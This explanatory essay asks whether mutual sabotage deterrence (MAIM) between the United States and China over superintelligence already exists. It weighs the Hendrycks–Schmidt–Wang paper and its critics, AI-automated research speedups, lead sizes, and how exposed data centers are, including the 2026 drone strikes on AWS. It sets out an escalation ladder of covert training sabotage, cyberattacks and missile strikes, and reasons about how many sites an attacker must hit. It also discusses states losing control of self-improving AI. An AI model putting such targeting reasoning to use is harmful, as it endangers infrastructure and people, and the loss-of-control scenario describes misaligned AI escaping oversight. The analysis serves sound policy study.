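# Does mutual sabotage deterrence between the leading AI powers already exist?

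## What exactly is claimed to exist already?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a claimed condition of world politics in which the threat of sabotage keeps the leading AI powers from trying to dominate one another through AI. In this condition, each power knows that if it tried, its rivals would hack, corrupt or bomb the project before it could succeed. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which a first strike would destroy the attacker too.

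*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The center announced a short paper and a longer expert version in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. The expert version went online on March 7, 2025, and the three revised it on April 14. Much of it is advice to governments, but it also makes the factual claim that the "AI superpowers" (commentators usually take these to be the United States and China) are already in the condition of MAIM.

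The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Governments would care about it because it might bring a decisive strategic advantage, which Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, define as a position so strong that even nuclear-armed adversaries could not put up significant resistance. Hendrycks and his co-authors single out one route, an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously and build their own successors. They ask the reader to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies sped progress up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become too large for a rival ever to close. The state that began the recursion might also lose control of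 it, so rivals would have a reason to stop it whether they expected that state to succeed or fail.

The means of stopping a rival's AI project form an escalation ladder, a list of responses ordered from mild to severe. The ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, missile strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities.

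### What a deterrent needs

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes deterrence as shaping how others perceive risk in order to influence what they do. A threat deters only if the side making it has both the capability and the will to carry it out, and the other side believes that it has both. A missile deters nobody if it cannot reach its target or if its owner would plainly never fire it.

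Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as a bank vault does, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the failure, as a prison sentence does. MAIM is mostly denial, since the attack falls on the AI project itself. It also includes a little punishment, since Hendrycks and colleagues mention that states could threaten assets unrelated to AI.

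A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Let *G* be what a state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds, *C* what it loses if a rival wrecks the project, and *P* any further punishment, all measured against what the state would have had by holding back. Let *q* be the state's own estimate of the chance that a rival will attack and that the attack will work. A state that simply weighs expected gains and losses will go ahead when

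(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × (*C* + *P*),

or in other words when *q* is below *G* / (*G* + *C* + *P*). If *G* is 100, *C* is 10 and there is no punishment, the state holds back only if it puts the chance of a successful attack above about 91 percent. Add a punishment of 90 and the figure drops to 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general: when the prize is very large, denial alone has to be nearly certain before it deters anyone.

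Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research organization, and his colleagues press this point in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Halting an AI program, they argue, leaves a state about as badly off as being attacked, because it loses the program either way. In the terms above, *C* is then zero, and without punishment only certainty would deter the state. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in effect that a state can stop racing without halting everything. If rivals threaten to attack only especially risky methods, such as a recursion, the state can switch to safer ones and keep the rest of its AI industry. It then has something to lose, so *C* is no longer zero. This is a good reply, but it works only if the threatened state can tell which activities would provoke an attack.

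A red line is the act or threshold that would trigger the threatened response. Hendrycks and Khoja offer the recursion as one. They argue that red lines need not be exact, and point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive, and that no rival has tried to find out. The comparison is limited because a cyberattack that blacks out a country is a distinct event, while a research program may become dangerous gradually. For the same reason, the attack that MAIM threatens is, strictly speaking, preventive, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. A preemptive attack answers an imminent threat, though Hendrycks and his co-authors use both words.

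### The paper's several wordings

The three vary in how much they claim exists already. In the abstract, they define MAIM as a "deterrence regime" and write that it "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". They make a milder claim in the executive summary, which Hendrycks reproduced in his launch post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence). There they write that "we are already approaching" a dynamic similar to MAD, so it does not exist yet, and they describe a "potentially stable deterrence regime" whose upkeep "could require care". Their claim is weaker still in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article for the general public that accompanied the paper's release, where they write that "we may soon enter a parallel deterrence dynamic".

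The body of the paper also varies in how much it claims. Section 4.1 is titled "MAIM Is the Default Regime", which suggests something that comes about unless somebody prevents it. Hendrycks and colleagues write there that the relative ease of spying on and sabotaging a rival's project "yields a form of deterrence". A few lines later they add a condition: "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". The caption of the figure comparing MAIM with MAD repeats this condition, saying that both can describe the present situation "once MAIM is common knowledge". Common knowledge is a demanding standard, since each side must know the fact, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that it knows, and so on. Section 4.2 opens with "today's default condition of MAIM", then says that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge for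 deterrence to hold, and closes by saying that a standoff "may arise by default".

A charitable reader can reconcile most of this by assuming that the ingredients of the deterrent are already in place and governments only need to notice them. But if deterrence works by influencing the other side's thinking, a threat cannot deter a government that hasn't recognized it. The abstract, which is the part most people read, omits the condition that governments must recognize the threat, and the April revision still contains the words "already describes".

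The wording also varies on whether rivals would carry out sabotage or threaten it. In the paper's abstract, rivals respond to a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage, and in the March executive summary they "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the TIME article of the same week, they might turn to "threatening sabotage". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* also refers to the threat of preventive sabotage rather than the act. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were summarizing the paper as a prediction that capable nations "would likely threaten to preemptively sabotage" a dangerous project. The emphasis moved towards the threat, although both versions had appeared in the first week.

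The change matters because deterrence works only if the threat of sabotage keeps anyone from making a bid for dominance. If rivals do sabotage a bid, deterrence has already failed.

### Three things "already exists" can mean

The claim that mutual sabotage deterrence already exists can mean three things, each needing different evidence. It can mean exposure, meaning that each side could disable the other's AI projects. Engineers and intelligence officers could in principle establish this without asking what any government thinks. It can also mean willingness, in that each side would attack if a rival's project became dangerous enough. This depends on decisions that leaders may not have made yet. Or it can mean a working deterrent, in which a state holds back because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Establishing this requires knowing why a government held back, which outsiders seldom learn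 at the time.

Exposure can exist without deterrence. Suppose a government runs its most advanced AI project in one data center, and a rival's agents have planted code in the cooling system that would shut the place down for a year. If the rival's leaders would never dare to use the code, there is exposure but neither willingness nor deterrence. Now suppose those leaders have privately resolved to use it if a recursion begins, but have told no one. The first government puts the chance of a successful attack at one in ten, far below the level that would stop it, and starts the recursion. The rival then uses the code and shuts down the data center. In this case there is both exposure and willingness, but still no deterrence.

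Deterrence can also exist without exposure. A government whose data center is safe inside a mountain may give up its plans because it believes a rival's bluff that it can reach the site. A government may also hold back because it lacks chips or money, or fears its own AI systems, so restraint alone is weak evidence of deterrence.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the race to build human-level AI, stresses the same gap. It argues that MAIM works only if the people who matter already believe in it, meaning that they see a substantial risk that pressing ahead will bring sabotage or military escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual sabotage as a possible default, but there the mechanism need not involve belief. If sabotage is easy enough, states could keep wrecking one another's projects, which would keep AI weak. That world would resemble the one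 Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, with no superintelligence and no dominant power, but it would have no working deterrent, even though states would be exposed to sabotage and willing to carry it out.

### Description or recommendation?

The debate is also unclear about whether MAIM describes how things are or will be, or prescribes how they should be. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that they could not tell which claim they were reading. They chose to examine the descriptive claim, and wrote that nations "do not yet operate under clear MAIM principles" and that the dynamic was not yet widely understood. If they were right, the common knowledge that the paper requires was absent when the paper appeared.

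Khoja replied in a comment under their essay. He conceded that whether MAIM was descriptive or normative "could have been clearer in the paper", and then separated the two. As a description, MAIM refers to "fortunate" features of AI development: states have the military means to watch and cripple rival projects that depend on huge concentrations of computing power, and they have an incentive to do so when a rival is pulling far ahead or seems likely to lose control. As a recommendation, it is the proposal that states preserve this mutual vulnerability even as the technology changes, for instance by keeping computing power centralized and not hardening it against attack. The descriptive part therefore covers vulnerability to sabotage and a motive for it. A motive is some evidence of willingness, though governments often have motives they never act on. Khoja did not write that any government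 was already holding back out of fear of sabotage.

Other readers have divided along the same line. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, reads the claim as being that MAIM "emerges naturally, but requires maintenance". *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to the development of superintelligence, describes MAIM as a regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. The text of their paper supports both readings. A commenter under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* on the forum LessWrong complained that the paper kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable, in what looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. This complaint concerns substance as well as rhetoric, because a deterrent consists partly of beliefs. Telling governments that they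 already deter one another is one way to bring that deterrence about, although it does not make the statement true when it is published.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later separated the two claims more carefully and estimated the probability of the descriptive one, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The estimate rests on three premises: China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (Delaney's credence is about 70 percent); given that, China takes action that sets American AI back by at least six months (60 percent); and given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. They are one analyst's judgments, and a commenter who thought China much readier to use low-level sabotage such as hacking arrived at about 60 percent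 for that milder form. Both figures are forecasts, and Delaney's descriptive claim could come true even if deterrence failed, because it is that threats "and/or actions" will stop the United States from reaching superintelligence alone, which includes a campaign of successful attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 essay, the latest statement from the paper's own side, partly concedes the point. Khoja thought it perhaps argued for AI deterrence better than the original paper had. They no longer call MAIM the default. They now describe the default as "unstructured preemption", in which states strike at one another's projects without agreed signals or limits. MAIM's escalation ladders, talks and inspections are an attempt to turn this into "a more stable deterrence dynamic". On this account, exposure to attack and a strong incentive to exploit it arise without anyone's effort, but governments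 would still have to build a stable deterrent.

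## Why might such a deterrent exist without anyone building it?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM needs no treaty, because it follows from what states fear and what they are able to do. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If one state builds superintelligence, it endangers the survival of the others, whether it controls the system or loses control of it.
2. The others will not accept this danger, and will disable the project rather than wait.
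3. They have the means to disable it.
4. A state that is tempted to race can foresee that its rivals will do this.
5. It therefore holds back, without any treaty telling it to.

If the racing state keeps control, the danger is military. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries even though their nuclear weapons still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize their nuclear deterrent, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher, or by shooting down any missiles fired in retaliation. They argue that superintelligence would speed up all military research, so its sole owner would get to the next weapon before anyone else, though they don't predict which of these weapons would arrive first.

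If the racing state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, including its allies. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think a state that used AI to develop better AI at full speed would probably lose control, even with the best existing safeguards. They also expect competition to make governments reckless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who think losing an AI race would be as bad as a catastrophe might accept a risk of losing control above ten percent.

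As the earlier calculation showed, the conclusion does not follow from foresight alone.

### The escalation ladder

The example ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues give has five rungs.

| Rung | Kinds of action |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on an AI developer's communications, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a trained model; secretly making the training of a new one go badly |
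| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupting data centers or their power supply; deleting code |
| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on data centers or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centers; threats against things unrelated to AI |

Espionage does no damage itself, but a government can use it to learn what a rival is doing and decide which further step, if any, is worth taking. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary, since cyberattacks could do enough damage.

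An escalation ladder makes the threat easier to use. A government with only missiles would have to choose between starting a war and doing nothing, so a rival could advance in small steps, none of them worth a war. Milder options let the government respond in proportion to a small provocation. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the powers to spell out the rungs in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the opening of a general war.

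Hendrycks and Khoja add that each step up the ladder shows the racing state that its rivals are becoming more alarmed and are prepared to go further. The racing state may also have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research even if no further attack comes. If it protects its projects anyway and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

Covert sabotage fits this account poorly. Part of its appeal is that training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the victim may blame an ordinary fault, which limits the diplomatic damage. But a government that thinks its own engineers made a mistake doesn't learn that a rival is willing to sabotage its projects. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it doesn't deter anyone unless the victim at least suspects what happened.

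### The later defense

The essay that Hendrycks and Khoja published in September 2025 better explains how a deterrent could arise without a decision to create one. They reply to critics who doubted that governments would have the foresight to prepare, arguing that very little is necessary because intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. They add that many analysts in the American security establishment already understand the strategic argument, and that one should assume Chinese analysts do too. They offer no evidence about the Chinese analysts, but the point about routine work is plausible without it. A state could acquire the means to cripple a rival's AI project before its leaders had thought much about doing so. Those leaders would still have to decide whether to act, so routine preparation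 is better evidence that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage than that states are willing to carry it out.

Another objection was that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to adapt to strategic facts, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a forecast of what governments will come to accept isn't evidence that a deterrent already exists.

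Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't need two things that nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate, so its weapons must survive a first strike and it must know who fired. Wildeford and Delaney objected that both conditions are in doubt under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM involves no retaliation. A rival disrupts the project because the project itself is a threat, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear program. A state that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible.

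Threats from several countries can combine to deter a racing state, even if it doesn't know which of them to fear. Suppose it thinks that each of two rivals independently has a 30 percent chance of wrecking its project. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 51 percent. A saboteur still has to worry about being identified and facing reprisals, which affects whether its threat is believable.

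### Who else thinks it could be the default

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a regime of mutual sabotage threats "may be a default", though they are quite uncertain how likely or stable it would be. They attach several conditions. Rivals must be able to detect and stop dangerous work before a country can secretly advance beyond the permitted level. Outsiders must be able to monitor the red lines. The saboteur must be able and willing to act, and the damage must be large enough to change the other side's mind. Security at the AI projects must keep out terrorists but not foreign governments.

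They see two ways these conditions could lapse. The victim may close a weakness after each attack, until the saboteurs run out of methods. And AI systems that can automate AI research might make breakout times very short, even for a country with limited computing power. The second possibility is awkward for MAIM, because automated research is also supposed to make a rival's project frightening enough to attack.

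Oscar Delaney also thinks the descriptive claim could be true, but puts the probability at about 25 percent. Michael Mazarr of RAND is more doubtful. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be thinking in these terms so far. He says American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on China suggest that its experts see a gradual competition in which the spread and use of AI matter as much as the best model. If he is right, neither government yet believes the first premise, whether or not it is true.

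### Would a small lead become decisive?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt the first premise, because one country may never get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In a comment under their essay, Khoja replied that the gap in capability matters, and that this gap can grow even if the gap in time stays the same.

Some arithmetic makes his point clearer. Suppose that a follower is *L* months behind and that a recursion multiplies the leader's pace by *s*. By the time the follower reaches the point where the recursion began, the leader has made

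*L* × *s*

months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. With a six-month lead and a tenfold speedup, that is 60 months, or five years. If the follower now starts an equally fast recursion of its own, it remains six months behind by the calendar and five years behind in capability. With only a doubling of pace, the same lead is worth one year. The sum assumes that the follower gets no speedup before its own recursion begins and that neither side's progress slows down.

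Hendrycks and Khoja add that most of the leading AI companies are planning for such a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They argue that a state can't base its security on the hope that these companies are wrong. This makes the premise easier to meet, because a serious chance of domination may be enough to make a government feel threatened.

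Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through many incremental steps and at different times in different fields. He thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making are too complex for even a very intelligent AI to master quickly. Many of the AI's advantages would also take years to become tangible, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. If he is right, no single moment would give one country the chance to impose its will.

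Part of his case is supported if the follower stays six months behind, because the follower's AI can then design any weapon six months after the leader's AI can. The leader would have to build and use the weapon within that time, or use its advantage to slow the follower down. Six months is very little time to produce a missile defense system, but it could be plenty for a cyberweapon, which needs no factory.

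The follower might also catch up by theft. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Khoja agreed that theft narrows the gap and therefore suggested counting it as a maiming attack, as the ladder does. But a stolen model soon goes out of date in a recursion. If progress is ten times faster than before, a month-old copy is behind by ten months of progress at the old pace. A thief would also need chips to run thousands of copies, and the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) calls chips America's "one undeniable advantage" over China.

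Nuclear weapons may also keep their value. Wildeford and Delaney think that a country could probably harden its nuclear forces enough to preserve a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. It might then be much weaker than the leader, but it would not be at the leader's mercy. Hendrycks and Khoja think that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Nobody can test this in advance, so a cautious planner would have to take the possibility seriously and weigh it against the risk that attacking a nuclear power's data centers would itself start a war.

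None of these replies addresses loss of control. Secure missiles and a stolen copy of the leading model don't protect a country from an AI that nobody controls, and this danger doesn't depend on anyone having a large lead. The first premise is therefore stronger than its critics allow, provided that governments believe the danger is real.

### How much AI research do AI systems do?

The value of *s* in the arithmetic above depends on how much of AI research AI now does. AI has taken over a good deal of that work during 2026, but the full recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe has not begun.

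Anthropic reported in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that its AI model, Claude, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work and fully autonomous in none of it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude models grade them, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though grading errors would not easily explain so large a rise since February.

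How much faster the research goes is a better measure for the present question. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On a benchmark index, the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis included other developers' models. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself,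 though researchers spoke of "signs of life". Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Sources disagree about what happens next. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the coming year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR's tests later in November showed the unevenness that Mazarr expects. Models were strong at coding, where a computer can check the answer, and weaker on work that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff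 found none of the evaluations useful.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the evidence as a strong sign that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but a weaker sign that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The doubling came without a matching acceleration in computing power, which counts against the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra research labor nearly useless. A shortage could still slow progress later. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

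In Davidson's milder case, a six-month lead gives the leader an advantage worth 12 to 18 months of progress at the old pace. Rivals would have good reason to worry about that, but it is probably still much smaller than the gap between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs, the comparison Hendrycks and colleagues use. Their premise is much more convincing if the speedup is tenfold or keeps growing.

### How far ahead is the United States?

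The arithmetic also depends on the size of the lead, and estimates of it varied considerably in 2026. Volz and Metz reported in September that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months. A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

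The gap in test scores has swung more widely. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the gap had shrunk to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. At the end of that month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. On the new version, the best American model scores 65 and the best Chinese model scores 47. A Chinese model that had ranked fourth on the old version fell well down the list.

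The change of test explains much of that drop. Even so, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are US models ahead again?"), considers the revision reasonable because the ability to work for a long time on hard coding and scientific problems is what matters now. Qi suspects that AI-assisted self-improvement is helping the Americans widen their lead. If that is right, the gap is widest in the skills that recursive self-improvement would use. Scores for public models may also understate the lead, since American companies have stronger unreleased models.

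With research at twice its old pace, a lead of four to nine months is worth 8 to 18 months of progress at the old pace. Even that is a generous estimate of the lead, because METR's estimate covers only Anthropic and the calculation assumes that Chinese developers get no speedup from their own AI systems. On present evidence, the American lead is not decisive. If research sped up tenfold, the same lead would be worth roughly three to seven years, and the trend in automation makes that possibility harder to dismiss than it was in early 2025.

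### Which premises support which meaning

Exposure requires only that states be able to disable a rival's project, so it could exist even if superintelligence were impossible.

A state's willingness to sabotage a rival's AI project depends on whether it sees the project as a danger and refuses to accept that danger. The dispute over how much power a lead in AI would give a rival matters most here. If leaders expect a rival to be a year or so ahead while their own nuclear forces remain intact, they have much less reason to risk a war than if they expect to be helpless. Fear of losing control of AI could be a separate motive for sabotage.

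A working deterrent requires all of this, and the racing state must also expect an attack and hold back because of it. Routine work by spies and cyber commands does little to create that expectation, because agencies usually keep such preparations secret so that rivals can't fix the vulnerabilities they plan to exploit.

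## Could each power disable the other's leading AI project?

Exposure is the easiest of the three meanings to check. In late 2026 the United States and China could probably each seriously damage the other's leading AI project. It is much less clear that either could stop the other's project, and the American project would be harder to stop than the Chinese one.

### Large sites in plain view

The first argument that leading AI projects are exposed to attack is the size of their data centers. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a list by the research group Epoch AI, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. About four in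 five of these data center estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real order of the three may be different.

A site like this is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them with satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often works out a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. An intelligence agency can presumably do at least as well. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as "costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable". They have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, as *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) notes of Amazon's, but these would not stop a missile.

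Developers could build data centers underground, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this would not be easy for the largest ones because of their size and the heat they give off. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A buried thousand-megawatt site would have to release about a thousand megawatts of heat through equipment at the surface, and an attacker could target that equipment or the power lines instead.

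Digging also takes time, and a developer that builds more slowly falls behind. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. If a developer planned a data center to match the largest one at the time of opening, but then spent an extra year putting it underground, it would open with less than a third of the capacity of the new leader. Some governments may accept this delay. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the United Arab Emirates was considering underground data centers in September 2026, after Iranian drones had hit ordinary ones there.

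### Chips and laboratory security

Hendrycks and Khoja also point to the supply of AI chips, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years. Companies make and package most of these chips in Taiwan, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving the work to the United States would take years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) says American data centers may also be unable to get the transformers, copper cabling and rare earth magnets they need.

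A blockade would work slowly, however. It would stop a project from growing, but the developer could keep running the chips it already had, and if it had enough of them, it could still start an intelligence recursion. Cutting off supplies is therefore a good way to keep a rival from getting close to superintelligence, but it is unlikely to stop one that is nearly there.

The third weakness is security inside the AI companies. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, call it "remarkably lax" at most laboratories and think that a well-resourced state can get at their information, but they do not say which laboratories they mean. Wildeford and Delaney's judgment about theft supports this view even though they argue against MAIM, and this agreement between opponents deserves some weight. Both judgments date from 2025. The companies have had more than a year to improve their security, and they have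 good reasons not to publish the details.

Theft is also easier than sabotage in that a thief needs to copy a model only once, while a saboteur has to change something without anyone noticing or destroy every copy the developer could fall back on. Lax security is thus better evidence that a rival could steal a project's results than that it could shut the project down. Hidden access in the hardware would be more useful to a saboteur, and *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project built from existing components might have Chinese "trojan horses" deep inside its data centers.

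### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iran's attack on an American company's data centers in March 2026 provides some direct evidence of how such buildings fare when attacked. The United States and Israel had begun a military campaign against Iran, which struck back at Gulf states that host American bases. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, reported that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes also interrupted power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

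AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centers some distance apart, so that an accident in one zone should leave the others working. At first the arrangement seemed to hold. On March 3 Chan described the disruption as localized and limited, although Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the same day that Amazon was already warning of a "prolonged" recovery. Three weeks later, new drone attacks in the area interrupted the Bahrain service again, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that a second Bahrain zone failed in April and the whole region went offline.

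AWS's Bahrain region was still offline on 15 September, when the company announced that it could not restore access to anything stored only there or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It was still working on the other two Emirates zones and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. AWS has three sites in Bahrain and could not restart several of them, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach.

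These attacks are good evidence that commercial data centers are fragile. Drones put sites run by AWS, a large and well-run company, out of use for at least five months, and AWS conceded that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its redundancy could handle. Data centers that cope well with fires and power cuts may still be vulnerable to repeated attacks.

Iran's strikes on cloud sites in the Gulf are weaker evidence about an attack on a superpower's homeland. Bahrain is just across the Gulf from Iran, while New Carlisle is in the American Midwest, some 10,000 kilometers from Beijing. China would need long-range missiles, or weapons already inside the United States, and it would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power. Iran was also already at war, so it had much less to lose. And the Gulf sites provided general cloud services and did not house anyone's leading AI project, which would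 presumably have better protection and more copies of anything important.

The customers' experience is harder to reconcile with MAIM. They permanently lost only what they had kept in one place, and those with copies elsewhere moved and carried on.

On October 20, 2025, a software fault at an AWS data center in northern Virginia set off more than 6.5 million website outages, by the Foreign Policy Research Institute's count, and Amazon fixed it within a day. A cyberattack might similarly reach many sites at once and be over quickly, whereas the damage from the drones stayed local and lasted for months. A saboteur would want damage that was both widespread and lasting, which neither event caused.

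### How many sites would an attacker have to hit?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think the threat fails at this point. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

"Hundreds" is a reasonable figure if the aim is to end a country's AI work. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that the sites it tracked at the end of March 2026 had the computing power of 5.2 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million by the end of 2025, so about three quarters of the world's AI computing power was outside those sites. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) covered 75 sites in August. If the rest of the chips were in sites of the same average size, there would be nearly 300 sites in all. The real number is probably higher, because Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites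 first. This is a rough count for the whole world, but most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are American.

But MAIM only requires a rival to stop a project that is about to become dangerous, not to end all AI work. Such a project might depend on two or three sites, at least while it is training a new model, because training needs a great many chips packed closely together. *Data Center Warfare*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, mentions clusters of more than 100,000 chips. On this view, Mazarr's number is a hundred times too high.

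The United States has more than one leading developer. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and OpenAI uses Abilene, so an attack that ruined only one of these sites would leave another American company close to the same goal. A rival that feared American dominance would have to attack every company that could reach it within the next few months.

Second, a recursion may be easier to spread across many sites than a training run. Once developers have trained a model, they can run copies of it in many buildings, so 10,000 artificial researchers would not all need to be in the same one. They would need a lot of computing power for their experiments, some of which would be large training runs, and this would limit where the work could be done. But the recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja offer as a red line, is probably less exposed to attack than the training that comes before it.

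Suppose an attack on any one of a project's sites has a 0.9 probability of disabling that site, independently of the others. If the project has five sites, the probability of disabling all of them is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With ten sites it is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so the attacks would probably fail to shut down all ten.

The chance of success depends heavily on whether the attacker must destroy all ten sites. If the project stalls once it has lost eight, the chance is 93 percent. In the earlier calculation, a state with an enormous amount to gain and little to lose held back only if it put the chance of a successful attack above about 91 percent. The threat of the same attack could therefore just barely deter that state if its project could not continue with two sites, but fall far short if it could. Even the 93 percent figure assumes that the rival is certain to attack.

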